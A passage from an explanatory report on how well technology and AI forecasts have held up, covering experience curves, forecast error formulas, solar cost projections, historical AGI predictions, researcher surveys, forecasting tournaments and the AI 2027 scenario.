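where A, B, g and w are constants that differ between technologies. Nagy and colleagues fitted each rule to the data before a given year, forecast the later years in the record, and repeated this for every possible starting year. They measured errors in logarithms, so a forecast of twice the actual cost counted the same as a forecast of half.

Wright's law made the best forecasts, with Moore's law close behind. Errors varied about ten times as much between technologies as between rules. A rule that combined Moore's and Wright's laws fitted past data well but forecast so badly that Nagy and colleagues dropped it from the final comparison.

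The two laws performed similarly because production usually grew exponentially. If x grows as e^(rt), Wright's law becomes

C = B · e^(−wrt)

which is Moore's law with g = wr. For example, suppose cost falls by 20% with each doubling of cumulative production, and production doubles every three years. Both laws then give a fall of about 7% a year. If production slowed to one doubling every six years, Wright's law would give a fall of under 4% a year, while Moore's law would still give 7%.

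A later comparison, *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017), found that the two laws usually erred in the same direction and by similar amounts, though Wright's law was slightly more accurate.

The two laws differ on inevitability, because under Moore's law costs fall over time whatever anyone does, but under Wright's law they fall only as long as people keep making the product. The 62 records include too few cases in which production stopped growing exponentially to show which law is right. Accurate trend forecasts are therefore not evidence that a trend would continue if people decided to stop production.

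### How far wrong a trend forecast is likely to be

In *How predictable is technological progress?*, Farmer and Lafond (2015) worked out how large the errors of a Moore's law forecast should be. They treated the logarithm of cost as a random walk with drift, meaning it changes each year by a constant amount plus a random shock. After a shock, the cost continues from its new level instead of returning to the old trend line.

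The forecaster averages the last m yearly changes to estimate the trend, and extends it from the latest cost. If K is the standard deviation of the yearly shocks, the error in log cost h years ahead has a variance of

K² · (h + h²/m)

The first term, h, comes from future shocks. Each year's shock adds K² to the variance, so h years add K²h, and no amount of past data can reduce this. The second term comes from misjudging the trend. An average of m noisy changes has a variance of K²/m, and the same error recurs every year, so after h years its variance is K²h²/m. The two terms are equal when the forecast reaches as far ahead as the data reach back, and the second is larger for longer forecasts.

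Suppose a forecaster has ten past changes (m = 10) and K is 0.1, so costs typically stray from the trend by about 10% a year. For a forecast ten years ahead, the variance is 0.01 × (10 + 10) = 0.2. Its square root is 0.45, and e^0.45 is about 1.6, so the typical error is a factor of 1.6 in either direction. For twenty years ahead, the variance is 0.01 × (20 + 40) = 0.6, and the typical error is a factor of 2.2.

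Farmer and Lafond tested the formula with 6,391 hindcasts of up to 20 years on 53 technologies, basing each forecast on only five past changes. The errors grew with the horizon as the formula predicts, but the average squared error was about twice the predicted size. They attributed the excess to shocks in neighbouring years tending to go the same way. Correcting for this raises the typical errors in the example to factors of about 1.8 and 2.8.

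The hindcasts are far from independent, because forecasts from neighbouring years share most of their data. About a fifth concern the price of milk in the United States, because that record is 79 years long. Farmer and Lafond allowed for the overlap by simulating whole sets of records. Giving every technology equal weight made little difference to the results.

They also found that using more past data, up to 16 yearly changes, made forecasts more accurate. The trends were evidently steady enough for old data to remain useful. More than 11 years ahead, progress was somewhat slower than forecast, though few records were long enough to test this.

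### From a cost to a date

People who ask when a technology will arrive often want to know when it will become cheap enough. Let D be the logarithm of today's cost divided by the target cost, and g the yearly fall in log cost. The central forecast is that the cost will reach the target after D/g years. The chance that it will be below the target in year h is the probability that a standard normal variable is less than

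(gh − D) / (K · √(h + h²/m))

The table uses the same m and K as before. The targets differ so that each technology has an even chance of being below its target in ten years.

| Yearly fall in cost | Target, as a share of today's cost | One chance in six | Even chance | Five chances in six |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18% | 14% | Year 8 | Year 10 | Year 13 |
| 10% | 37% | Year 7 | Year 10 | Year 17 |
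| 5% | 61% | Year 5 | Year 10 | Year 35 |

The error in cost at ten years is the same in every row, but it produces a larger error in years when the trend is slow. Dividing the typical error in log cost by g gives a rough estimate of the error in years, about two for the fastest trend in the table and nine for the slowest. The late dates are further out than this estimate suggests because the error in cost keeps growing in the meantime. With the slowest trend, the chance never rises above about 94%, because ten noisy changes leave a 6% chance that the underlying trend isn't downward.

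In practice the contrast is smaller, because technologies that improve quickly also tend to have larger shocks. In Farmer and Lafond's data, K is roughly 0.02 + 0.76g. With these values of K, the chance of arrival rises from one in six to five in six between 7 and 15 years out for the fastest trend, and between 6 and 18 years out for the slowest. The width of this range depends on how steep the trend is relative to its noise, so a steep trend alone doesn't guarantee a precise date.

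### Solar power

Solar power is the best-known success of these methods. In *Empirically grounded technology forecasts and the energy transition*, Way, Ives and colleagues (2022) compared actual costs with 2,905 projections from nine teams whose models inform climate policy. On average, the teams projected that the cost of installing solar power would fall by 2.6% a year between 2010 and 2020, and none projected as much as 6%. The cost actually fell by 15% a year, which adds up to about four fifths over the decade, rather than the roughly one quarter implied by the average projection.

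The International Energy Agency's projections were also much too high. According to Way and colleagues, a forecast published in 2010 that used Wright's law was far more accurate than any of them. Many modellers had also used Wright's law, but they limited how fast solar power could spread and set minimum costs, which actual costs later fell below. However, the modellers called their results projections under stated assumptions, not forecasts.

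Experts did poorly as well. Meng, Way and colleagues (2021), in *Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts*, compared past forecasts for six energy technologies with actual costs in 2019. The trend-based forecasts had central estimates closer to the actual costs than the experts' were, and ranges that included the actual cost more often. Nearly all forecasts of both kinds underestimated progress. Experts can also be too optimistic. Farmer and Lafond note that for several decades, forecasts of the cost of nuclear power in the United States were too low by a factor of about three.

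Way and colleagues gave their hindcasts an advantage that a real forecaster would not have. Wright's law predicts cost from cumulative production, and they used the production that actually followed. Someone forecasting in 2010 would also have had to predict how many solar panels people would install.

Since 2022 the record has been more mixed. The usual measure is the levelised cost, the average cost of electricity over a plant's lifetime, including construction and finance. PV Tech's *Solar PV and storage cost declines drive rapid fall in 'firm LCOE'* reports that solar's levelised cost fell by 90% between 2010 and 2024, to $44 per megawatt-hour. *Renewable power generation costs in 2025*, a report by Dardour, Ayres and Zamora (2026) for the International Renewable Energy Agency (IRENA), also gives $44 for 2025. IRENA expects costs to keep falling until 2035, but more slowly.

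Whether the decline in solar costs paused in 2024 depends partly on which cost is measured. IRENA's *Renewable Power Generation Costs in 2024* (2025) reports that the cost of installing solar plants fell by more than 10% that year, while the levelised cost rose by 0.6% because of financing and changes in where and how well the plants operated.

Two flat years are also weak evidence that the trend has ended. From 33 yearly changes, Farmer and Lafond estimated that the cost of solar panels fell by about 10% a year, with K at 0.15. If the cost of solar electricity behaved the same way, about a fifth of two-year periods and about an eighth of six-year periods would end with no fall in cost.

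We can now partly test a forecast by Nagy and colleagues. Using data up to 2009, they expected electricity from household solar systems to cost 6 cents per kilowatt-hour in 2020, with a likely range of 3 to 12, and 2 cents in 2030, with a range of 0.4 to 11. They put the cost for large plants at about two thirds of this, which gives central forecasts of about 4 cents for 2020 and 1.3 cents for 2030. The 2025 average of 4.4 cents is closer to the 2020 forecast than to the 2030 one. Inflation since the forecast explains part of the gap, but costs would have to start falling very quickly again to reach the central forecast for 2030. The range for 2030 is wide enough to include the 2025 cost.

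Way and colleagues' forecasts are harder to judge so soon. If the world replaces fossil fuels quickly, Way and colleagues expect with 95% probability that solar electricity will cost between $2 and $40 per megawatt-hour in 2050. The cost would need to fall by only a tenth from its 2025 level to enter that range.

### Technologies missing from the data

All these tests used technologies that had already been built and sold. Nagy and colleagues included every technology for which they could find at least ten consecutive years of cost and production data. This requirement excluded any product that failed after three years or that nobody managed to build.

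Farmer and Lafond started with 66 technologies and dropped 13 because their costs showed no statistically significant improvement over the whole record. This was reasonable for a study of improving technologies, but a forecaster partway through one of those records would not have known whether to exclude it. When Farmer and Lafond randomly removed half of the remaining technologies, forecast errors still grew in much the same way. This check shows that the result doesn't depend on a few unusual cases, but it doesn't show how including the 13 dropped technologies would have changed the errors.

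Nuclear power was one of the 13. The first commercial nuclear plant opened in 1956, and the first practical use of solar cells was on a satellite in 1958. By 2013 the price of solar panels had fallen by a factor of about 2,330, while the cost of nuclear electricity had roughly doubled or tripled. In 1960 neither technology had a long enough record to show which would become cheap. According to Way and colleagues, the costs of the vast majority of technologies have stayed roughly constant.

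*Experience rates of current and future geothermal power technologies* describes a method by Sievert and colleagues for forecasting a technology's costs without a long record. They asked experts how complex the technology was and how much each installation had to be customised, then used the past costs of similar technologies to estimate how fast it would improve. For three energy technologies, the projected cost ranges largely agreed with actual costs. But the method still requires a known design. Even then, forecasts that assume the same rate of learning can give very different costs, depending on whether experience with one version or in one region lowers costs for other versions or regions. *The structure of technological learning* found this for equipment that makes hydrogen from water.

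None of these rules predicts an invention, because a cost record begins only once somebody has made the product. There are no past prices to extend for a fusion plant that sells electricity, for example. In terms of the four grades of arrival, the rules apply after the first working example and can help to predict wide use.

### Trends in AI

A trend in performance can help predict when the first working example of a technology will appear if the measure tracks the ability in question and the forecaster knows what level is needed. Chess met both conditions, because the rating scale already covered both people and programs, and the rating of the world champion, Garry Kasparov, was public. In a 1995 textbook, Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig plotted the ratings of the best chess programs since 1965 and extended the line. According to Gruetzemacher and colleagues, Russell and Norvig correctly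 predicted that a program would overtake Kasparov in 1997. The forecast also looked only two years ahead. Gruetzemacher and colleagues note that no such scale exists for general machine intelligence.

Tests of performance trends have mostly covered short periods. *Quantitative Technology Forecasting* (2024), a review of trend methods, describes a study that fitted Moore's law to processor transistor counts from 1970 to 2014. The counts from the next four years all fell within the forecast range.

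METR's trend in the length of software tasks AI can complete has had a similar test. In early 2025, METR estimated that the best model, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, completed half of the tasks that take skilled people about an hour. At the long-run pace of doubling every seven months, that task length should have reached about 2.4 hours nine months later. METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.5, released that November, was 4 hours 49 minutes, about what doubling every four months, roughly the pace since 2024, would have given.

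The faster trend did better, but the test was weak because METR's margin of error for the newer model, from under two hours to more than twenty, included both forecasts. After three years, the two trends' forecasts differ by a factor of nearly 15. Farmer and Lafond found that longer records gave better forecasts of costs. In METR's case, the shorter record gave the closer forecast, perhaps because progress had sped up or because the estimate happened to be high.

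The error formula gives a rough idea of how precise a date from this trend could be. Suppose six years of data show task length doubling every seven months, and the trend reaches a target length in four years. If AI progress is as noisy as the cost of a technology improving at that speed, K would be about 0.9. There would then be a one-in-six chance of reaching the target within about two and a half years, and a five-in-six chance within about seven. METR's trend may be steadier than that, which would narrow this range. But the range doesn't include doubt about whether reaching the target would amount to AGI.

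Dates forecast from AI trends also depend on whether Moore's or Wright's law better describes progress, which is unsettled. AI companies have greatly increased their spending on computing power and research throughout the period that METR's trend covers. If progress depends on this spending, as Wright's law would suggest, anyone who extends the trend to a date for AGI is also forecasting that spending will keep growing as fast until then.

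## The record of forecasts about AI

For most of AI's history, researchers had no trend in capability to extrapolate, so they used their judgement to predict when human-level machines would arrive. Many of the predicted dates have now passed.

### Forecasts from 1957 to 1977

Herbert Simon, one of the founders of the field, made the most quoted of these forecasts when he wrote that within twenty years machines would be capable of doing "any work that a man can do". Writers usually date this to a book of 1965, but *What Should We Learn from Past AI Forecasts?* (Muehlhauser, 2016) traced it to 1960. In context the forecast is less extravagant than it sounds, because Simon expected people to keep an economic advantage in jobs such as operating earth-moving equipment or serving customers face to face. But he was wrong that machines would be technically able to do all work by 1980.

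The table grades this and other early forecasts as of December 2026.

| Forecast | Due | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| Simon, 1957: a computer will be world chess champion within ten years | 1967 | Wrong by 30 years |
| Simon, 1960: machines able to do any human work within 20 years | 1980 | Wrong |
| Marvin Minsky, 1961: machines "may" surpass us within our lifetime | No clear date | Cannot be scored |
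| I. J. Good, 1962: an intelligence explosion in 1978 | 1978 | Wrong |
| Poll of 1972: adult human level within 20 years (27% of answers) | 1992 | Wrong |
| Same poll: in 20 to 50 years (32%) | 2022 | Wrong |
| Same poll: in more than 50 years (42%) | After 2022 | Right so far |
| John McCarthy, 1977: five to 500 years | 2477 | Not due for centuries |
| Ray Kurzweil, 1999: human level by 2029 | 2029 | Not due |

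The British AI researcher Donald Michie reported the poll, which covered 67 British and American computer scientists. Grace (2015), in *Michie and overoptimism*, points out that they don't seem especially optimistic, although early AI researchers are famous for optimism. Their middle answer was that human-level AI would take about fifty years, or until 2022. Under the 30% rule from the studies of older forecasts, a forecast of exactly fifty years would still succeed if it arrived by 2037. Nobody seems to have asked the scientists how confident they were, so their calibration can't be checked.

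Some of the worst early forecasts may not be genuine. In 1970 *Life* magazine quoted Minsky as expecting a machine with average human intelligence in three to eight years. Minsky denied having said it, and the article also called Alan Turing "Ronald", which casts some doubt on its accuracy.

The optimists did not speak for the whole field. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, wrote in 1963 that machines smarter than people were "a long way in the future". Muehlhauser notes that most early papers on AI gave no dates at all, perhaps because sceptics had less reason to publish them. In 1965 the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus correctly predicted that the optimism would fade, but it would have been hard to know at the time whom to believe. Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh argue in *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (2014) that by every reasonable measure the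 scientists who founded the field at Dartmouth College in 1956 should have been more reliable than Dreyfus, an outsider with no background in computing.

Kurzweil's forecast that a computer would pass the Turing test by 2029 is one of the few with agreed rules, because he bet on it in 2002 with the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor. Each of three judges must interview the machine for two hours. Jones and Bergen reported in 2025 that people took OpenAI's GPT-4.5 for the human 73% of the time in five-minute conversations. Those conversations were too short to settle the bet, though the result would settle a looser version of the forecast in Kurzweil's favour.

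### A finding that rested on a spreadsheet error

For years the standard evidence against AI forecasts was Armstrong and Sotala's *How We're Predicting AI* (2012), which used a database of 95 dated predictions of human-level AI. More than a third of the predictions put human-level AI 15 to 25 years ahead, regardless of when they were made. Armstrong and Sotala also reported that experts' predictions were indistinguishable from those of non-experts.

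The second finding was a mistake. AI Impacts' *Can AI researchers say anything useful about when strong AI will arrive?* explains that the database recorded how each person reached the prediction, with "expert authority" as one possible entry, but not whether the person was an expert. Armstrong and Sotala had apparently read that entry as meaning that the forecaster was an expert. Kurzweil, Good and three others therefore appeared on both sides of the comparison. Armstrong and Sotala agree that there was an error.

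Armstrong then divided the predictions by the forecaster's occupation.

| Group | Predicted AI in 10–25 years | Predicted AI in more than 75 years |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers working on AGI | 54% | 8% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Everyone else | 13% | 50% |

The groups differ, although the numbers in each are small. The difference does not show that experts are more accurate, and it may even reflect a bias, since people who expect AI soon are more likely to choose a career in it. In *Accuracy of AI Predictions*, AI Impacts considers this plausible and adds that optimistic predictions are also more likely to be published. Overall, it judges predictions about AI to be less reliable than many other kinds but still fairly informative.

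The tendency to predict AI in about 20 years remained after the correction. But Muehlhauser found that about 70% of the forecasts in a closely related collection came from three small groups: the first AI scientists, a circle of futurists who knew each other in the 1990s, and people whom one blogger interviewed in 2011 and 2012. The pattern may reflect the views of these groups more than those of forecasters in general.

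### Surveys of AI researchers

Surveys avoid part of this problem, because they also reach researchers who would never have published a date. Katja Grace of AI Impacts has led the largest series. Her team emailed people who had recently published at leading AI conferences. The team asked some of them when unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, a milestone it called high-level machine intelligence. It asked others when machines would be able to carry out every occupation better and more cheaply.

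| Survey | Replies | Response rate | Even chance of machines doing every task | Even chance of machines doing every occupation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 21% | 2061 | 2138 |
| 2022 | 738 | 17% | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 15% | 2047 | 2116 |

The answers in the last two columns are 69 to 104 years apart. They should be nearly the same, because an occupation consists of tasks, and machines that could do every task better than people could also do every occupation. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues (2025), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, say they don't know why the answers differ. Only the question about tasks included the assumption that science would continue without major disruption, and the question about occupations came after others about particular jobs, such as surgeon and truck driver.

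A smaller change of wording also affected the forecasts. The team asked half of the respondents in which year the chance of high-level machine intelligence would reach 10%, 50% and 90%, and asked the other half what the chance would be after a fixed number of years. In 2023 the first group's answers put an even chance 17 years away, and the second group's put it 34 years away. A person with a settled view would give matching answers to both questions, so many respondents probably formed an opinion while filling in the form. In 2023 fewer than 8% said they had thought "a great deal" about when such machines would arrive.

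The low response rates seem to have done less harm. Grace and colleagues compared random samples of people who replied in 2023 with people who did not. Researchers in industry and those with more than 1,000 citations were less likely to reply, but most such characteristics had no clear link to the dates people gave. One exception was respondents with a first degree from Asia, who expected high-level machine intelligence 11 years sooner than other respondents.

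The forecast date for AI being able to do every task moved by one year between 2016 and 2022, then by 13 years in the next 14 months, which included the release of ChatGPT. Grace wrote in a forum thread in July 2025 that results from a 2024 survey would be out soon (AlexChalk (2025), in *AI Researcher Surveys with Similar Results to Katja Grace, 2024?*).

### Milestones and when AI reached them

None of these forecasts of human-level AI can be graded yet, but the surveys also asked about narrower milestones. In 2023, the blogger Scott Alexander graded 32 of them in *Through a Glass Darkly*. The table uses the median dates and early results he gives, and updates the mathematics entries to December 2026.

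| Milestone | Forecast in 2016 | Forecast in 2022 | Reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| Play poker well enough to win the World Series | 2019 | 2027 | 2019 |
| Write simple Python code, such as a sorting program | 2026 | 2025 | 2021 |
| Answer factual questions that have no definite answer | 2026 | 2032 | 2022 |
| Write a good high-school history essay | 2023 | 2025 | 2023 |
| Beat the best people at the video game Angry Birds | 2020 | 2024 | Not by 2023 |
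| Fold laundry as well and as fast as a shop employee | 2021 | 2027 | Not by 2023 |
| Match the best entrants in the Putnam mathematics contest | 2051 | 2027 | 2025 |
| Prove theorems fit for top mathematics journals | 2066 | 2037 | 2026 |

When Alexander graded the 2016 forecasts, six milestones had come sooner than expected and six later, which looked like excellent judgement. The 2022 forecasts did much worse, with nine milestones coming early and none late. Three of the nine had already happened when the researchers predicted them. ChatGPT achieved another five within about three months of the survey, which respondents had expected to take four to ten years.

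That comparison is partly unfair to the 2022 respondents. Their earliest median date was 2024, so in 2023 the only possible errors were milestones that had come early. A better test uses the dates by which respondents gave each milestone a 10% chance of arriving. If the respondents had been well calibrated, about three of the 32 milestones in total would arrive by those dates, but eight had already done so by 2023. The eight are not independent, since one product accounts for most of them, but the respondents were clearly too cautious about language models.

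Alexander suspects that people choose a number of years that sounds reasonable, such as six for something hard but possible, and give the same number whenever anyone asks. In the six years between the surveys, the typical forecast date moved three years later. It would have moved six years if people had given the same waiting time in both surveys.

The largest errors are in mathematics. In November 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek reported that its model had scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam contest, in which the best human entrant scored 90. This was 26 years earlier than forecast in 2016. In *The Mathocalypse* (2026), the computer scientist Scott Aaronson describes an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a long-standing problem about how closely computers can approximate the best solution to a puzzle. In November 2026 AI helped find a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture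 about prime numbers that had been open since 1859. Respondents to the 2023 survey had not expected AI to solve such a problem before 2047.

A strict grader could still object to the last row of the table, because the full wording requires AI to prove such theorems routinely and to choose them without help. These requirements could delay the date somewhat, but probably not to 2066.

Armstrong and colleagues had used the Riemann hypothesis as their example of a problem whose solution nobody could date. They distinguished problems that can be solved by "grind" (steady work and money) from those that need a new insight, and warned that predicted dates for AGI would be very unreliable if building it were like proving the hypothesis. They were right that nobody could date the proof, but AI companies produced it largely by making their systems larger and training them for longer. Grind may therefore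 be enough for machines to solve a problem that people would need a new insight to solve.

Since 2022, AI has mostly reached milestones in language, programming and mathematics earlier than researchers expected. In the 1960s, the published errors were predictions that AI would advance faster than it did. The two records are not fully comparable, because Simon and Good were predicting machines that could do almost everything, while most of the recent successes are single skills. A machine that does every task must also do the hardest one, so if automating laundry folding or house wiring takes until 2050, high-level machine intelligence will take at least that long, even if machines master mathematics much earlier.

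The definition of "feasible" also affects the grades. Grace and colleagues counted a task as feasible if one of the best-funded laboratories could choose to do it and succeed within a year. Some of these tasks may therefore have been feasible before anyone demonstrated them. Angry Birds may have been feasible for years if no leading laboratory thought it worth the effort.

### Early questions as tests of later ones

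A common proposal for judging long-term forecasts about AI without waiting until 2047 is to ask the same people about the next few years, score those answers, and give more weight to the long-range views of whoever does best.

Early events can test long-term forecasts only if the rival views disagree about those events. Suppose one view gives a milestone a 60% chance within three years and another gives it 20%. If it happens in that time, the odds shift by a factor of three towards the first view, so someone who had thought the two views equally likely should give the first 75%. If both views had given 90%, the result would not help us choose between them.

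Early results can test a long-term forecast only if the early and late events also depend on the same things. Progress in AI over the next three years depends mainly on methods and data centres that already exist, while progress over thirty years may depend on inventions, wars and laws that nobody can foresee. If the correlation between skill at three-year forecasts and skill at thirty-year forecasts were 0.2, a forecaster who beat 84% of people on the short-term questions would be expected to beat only about 58% on the long-term ones. Nobody has measured this correlation for AI, since the thirty-year results don't exist.

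Even at short range, AI seems harder to forecast than most subjects. Alexander cites an analysis of 1,373 questions on Metaculus, a website where thousands of people make forecasts. The site's combined forecasts beat a simple statistical baseline by an average of 1.25 points across all subjects, but by only 0.88 on the 56 questions about AI. One-year forecasts of test scores have done better. In a survey described in Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?*, the median forecasts of AI's performance in 2025 on five tests related to AI research were mostly accurate. Many participants also expected high-level machine intelligence by 2040, but the accuracy of the median one-year forecasts is weak evidence for that belief, because someone who expected progress to stall in 2030 could have made the same forecasts for 2025.

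### Specialists against superforecasters

The Forecasting Research Institute, a non-profit, asked the same people short-term and long-term questions in a 2022 tournament. The 169 participants included specialists in AI and other dangers, along with "superforecasters", generalists with excellent records on questions about world politics. They forecast threats to humanity up to 2100 and spent four months trying to persuade each other.

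Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that specialists and superforecasters had little success in persuading each other. The specialists remained more pessimistic, especially about AI. The median AI specialist gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38%.

The dates for several of the forecasts about AI have since passed, and both groups had underestimated progress. In a follow-up in September 2025, the institute looked at three tests of AI and at whether an AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. On average, the superforecasters had given the actual outcomes a probability of 9.7%, and the specialists 24.6%. They had put the chance of a gold medal by 2025 at 2.3% and 8.6%, respectively. AI systems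 from Google DeepMind and OpenAI reached that standard in July 2025.

The specialists were less wrong, and the medal result alone favours them by 8.6 to 2.3, or nearly four to one. But their advantage was in forecasting the speed of progress. The dispute over extinction also depends on whether people can control advanced AI and how governments would respond to it, which the medal forecasts did not test.

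Karger and colleagues give evidence that beliefs about the near and distant future of AI are only loosely connected. The participants most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the near future, so the early results could hardly test their distinctive views. Karger and colleagues suggest that people look for evidence that confirms their beliefs when there is little risk of being proved wrong soon. The follow-up also found little relationship between accuracy on the short questions and concern about long-run risks. Short questions can still be useful, but forecasters need to choose ones on which the long-range views imply different answers. Most of the tournament's short questions were not of that kind.

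### The expert panel

*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes an ongoing survey of AI experts and others that the institute began in June 2025. The first three rounds covered AI progress, scientific discovery, and the adoption and effects of AI. Experts had to explain their answers and spent a median of 44 minutes on each round, compared with the 16 minutes that Grace's team estimated for its 2023 survey.

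The panel's forecasts on one long-range question can already be scored. The question asked for the chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem, one of seven famous problems in mathematics, by 2040. According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a quarter of the experts gave about 81% or more, and another quarter gave about 30% or less. The Riemann hypothesis is one of the seven problems, and now that it has been proved, a forecast of 81% gets a Brier score of 0.04 and a forecast of 30% gets 0.49.

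The confident experts may have been right for the wrong reason. Many of them cited a January 2025 remark by the head of DeepMind that his company was close to solving one of the problems. That problem turned out to be about the equations of fluid flow, not prime numbers.

Wording affects these surveys too. The panel asked experts to divide their probability between scenarios of slow, moderate and rapid progress, and they gave the slow one 28%. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (2025), a forum post, argues that the description of each scenario strongly affects such a result. It cites an earlier survey by the institute about human extinction by 2100, in which people who answered in percentages gave a median of 5%. Those who answered in the form "1 in X", with examples of rare events for comparison, gave a figure 750,000 times smaller,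 or about 1 in 15 million. This is less of a problem for precise questions, such as the one about the Millennium problems, because an outcome eventually shows which answers were better.

### AI 2027

The best-known recent forecast is *AI 2027*, a scenario the AI Futures Project published in April 2025. It describes, month by month, how AI might take over programming in early 2027, then take over AI research, and become superintelligent by the end of that year. Its authors presented it as one plausible course of events, and some thought the most likely dates were later.

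In February 2026, the group graded its own predictions for 2025. It found that most of the qualitative predictions were on track, but measurable progress had run at about 65% of the predicted pace. For example, in the scenario AI scored 85% on a standard test of fixing software bugs by the middle of 2025, but the best real models scored about 75% that summer.

If everything else also moved at two thirds of the expected pace, the superhuman programmer that the scenario places in March 2027, 23 months after publication, would take about 35 months and arrive in early 2028. That is a small miss in years because the forecast is so short. But this calculation assumes a constant pace, and the scenario's most dramatic claim is that progress will accelerate once AI does the research. Results from 2025 can't test that claim, because the scenario predicted little acceleration by then. People who didn't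 write the scenario should also grade it, because forecasters tend to grade themselves generously.

### Whether AGI has arrived

Forecasts of AGI itself will be much harder to grade. Surveys have used at least three definitions of human-level AI, and these definitions give different results for the systems of December 2026.

| Definition | Met by December 2026? |
|---|---|
| Intelligence at the adult human level (poll of 1972) | Disputed, since nobody said how to measure it |
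| Able to do most human professions as well as a typical person (Müller and Bostrom's survey) | Disputed; much depends on how many physical jobs count |
| Able to do every task better and more cheaply than people (Grace's surveys) | No |

In February 2026 the philosopher Eddy Keming Chen and three colleagues argued in *Nature* that AI had already reached human-level general intelligence. They reasoned that no person can do everything, so it is unfair to expect a machine to. Someone who thinks an AGI must also do physical work will disagree, even if they accept the same facts about what AI can do.

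Forecasters can make predictions about AGI testable by listing what a system must do, as Metaculus does in its two most popular questions on general AI. The easier question's requirements include a university entrance exam and a video game, and the harder one's include expert-level questions and assembling a Lego set. Both also require passing a Turing test. People can check whether a system has met either list, even if they doubt that the list amounts to AGI. If someone predicted in 2016 only that "AGI will arrive by 2026", that forecast remains untested even though its date has come.

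A forecast can also be right about what AI can do and wrong about its effects. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, published in November 2026, Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan accept that AI is transformative and expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly. But they argue that the pace of its effects will depend mostly on how fast people and organisations change. They also see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and its performance on open-ended ones. The mathematical results fit this pattern well, because a computer can check a proof.

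The delay in *AI 2027* is much shorter, with superintelligent AI starting to remake industry within about a year. The researchers in Grace's 2023 survey were between the two. Their median estimates were a 20% chance that technological progress worldwide would speed up dramatically within two years of high-level machine intelligence, and an 80% chance within thirty.

Forecasters can test these views by dating the capability and the effect separately. For example, they could forecast when AI will do most of the research at a leading AI company and when annual economic growth in the United States will first exceed 10%. If growth is still ordinary a decade after AI takes over most of that research, Kapoor and his colleagues will have been right about the delay. If growth passes 10% within two years, they will have been wrong about it, even if all their forecasts about capability were correct.
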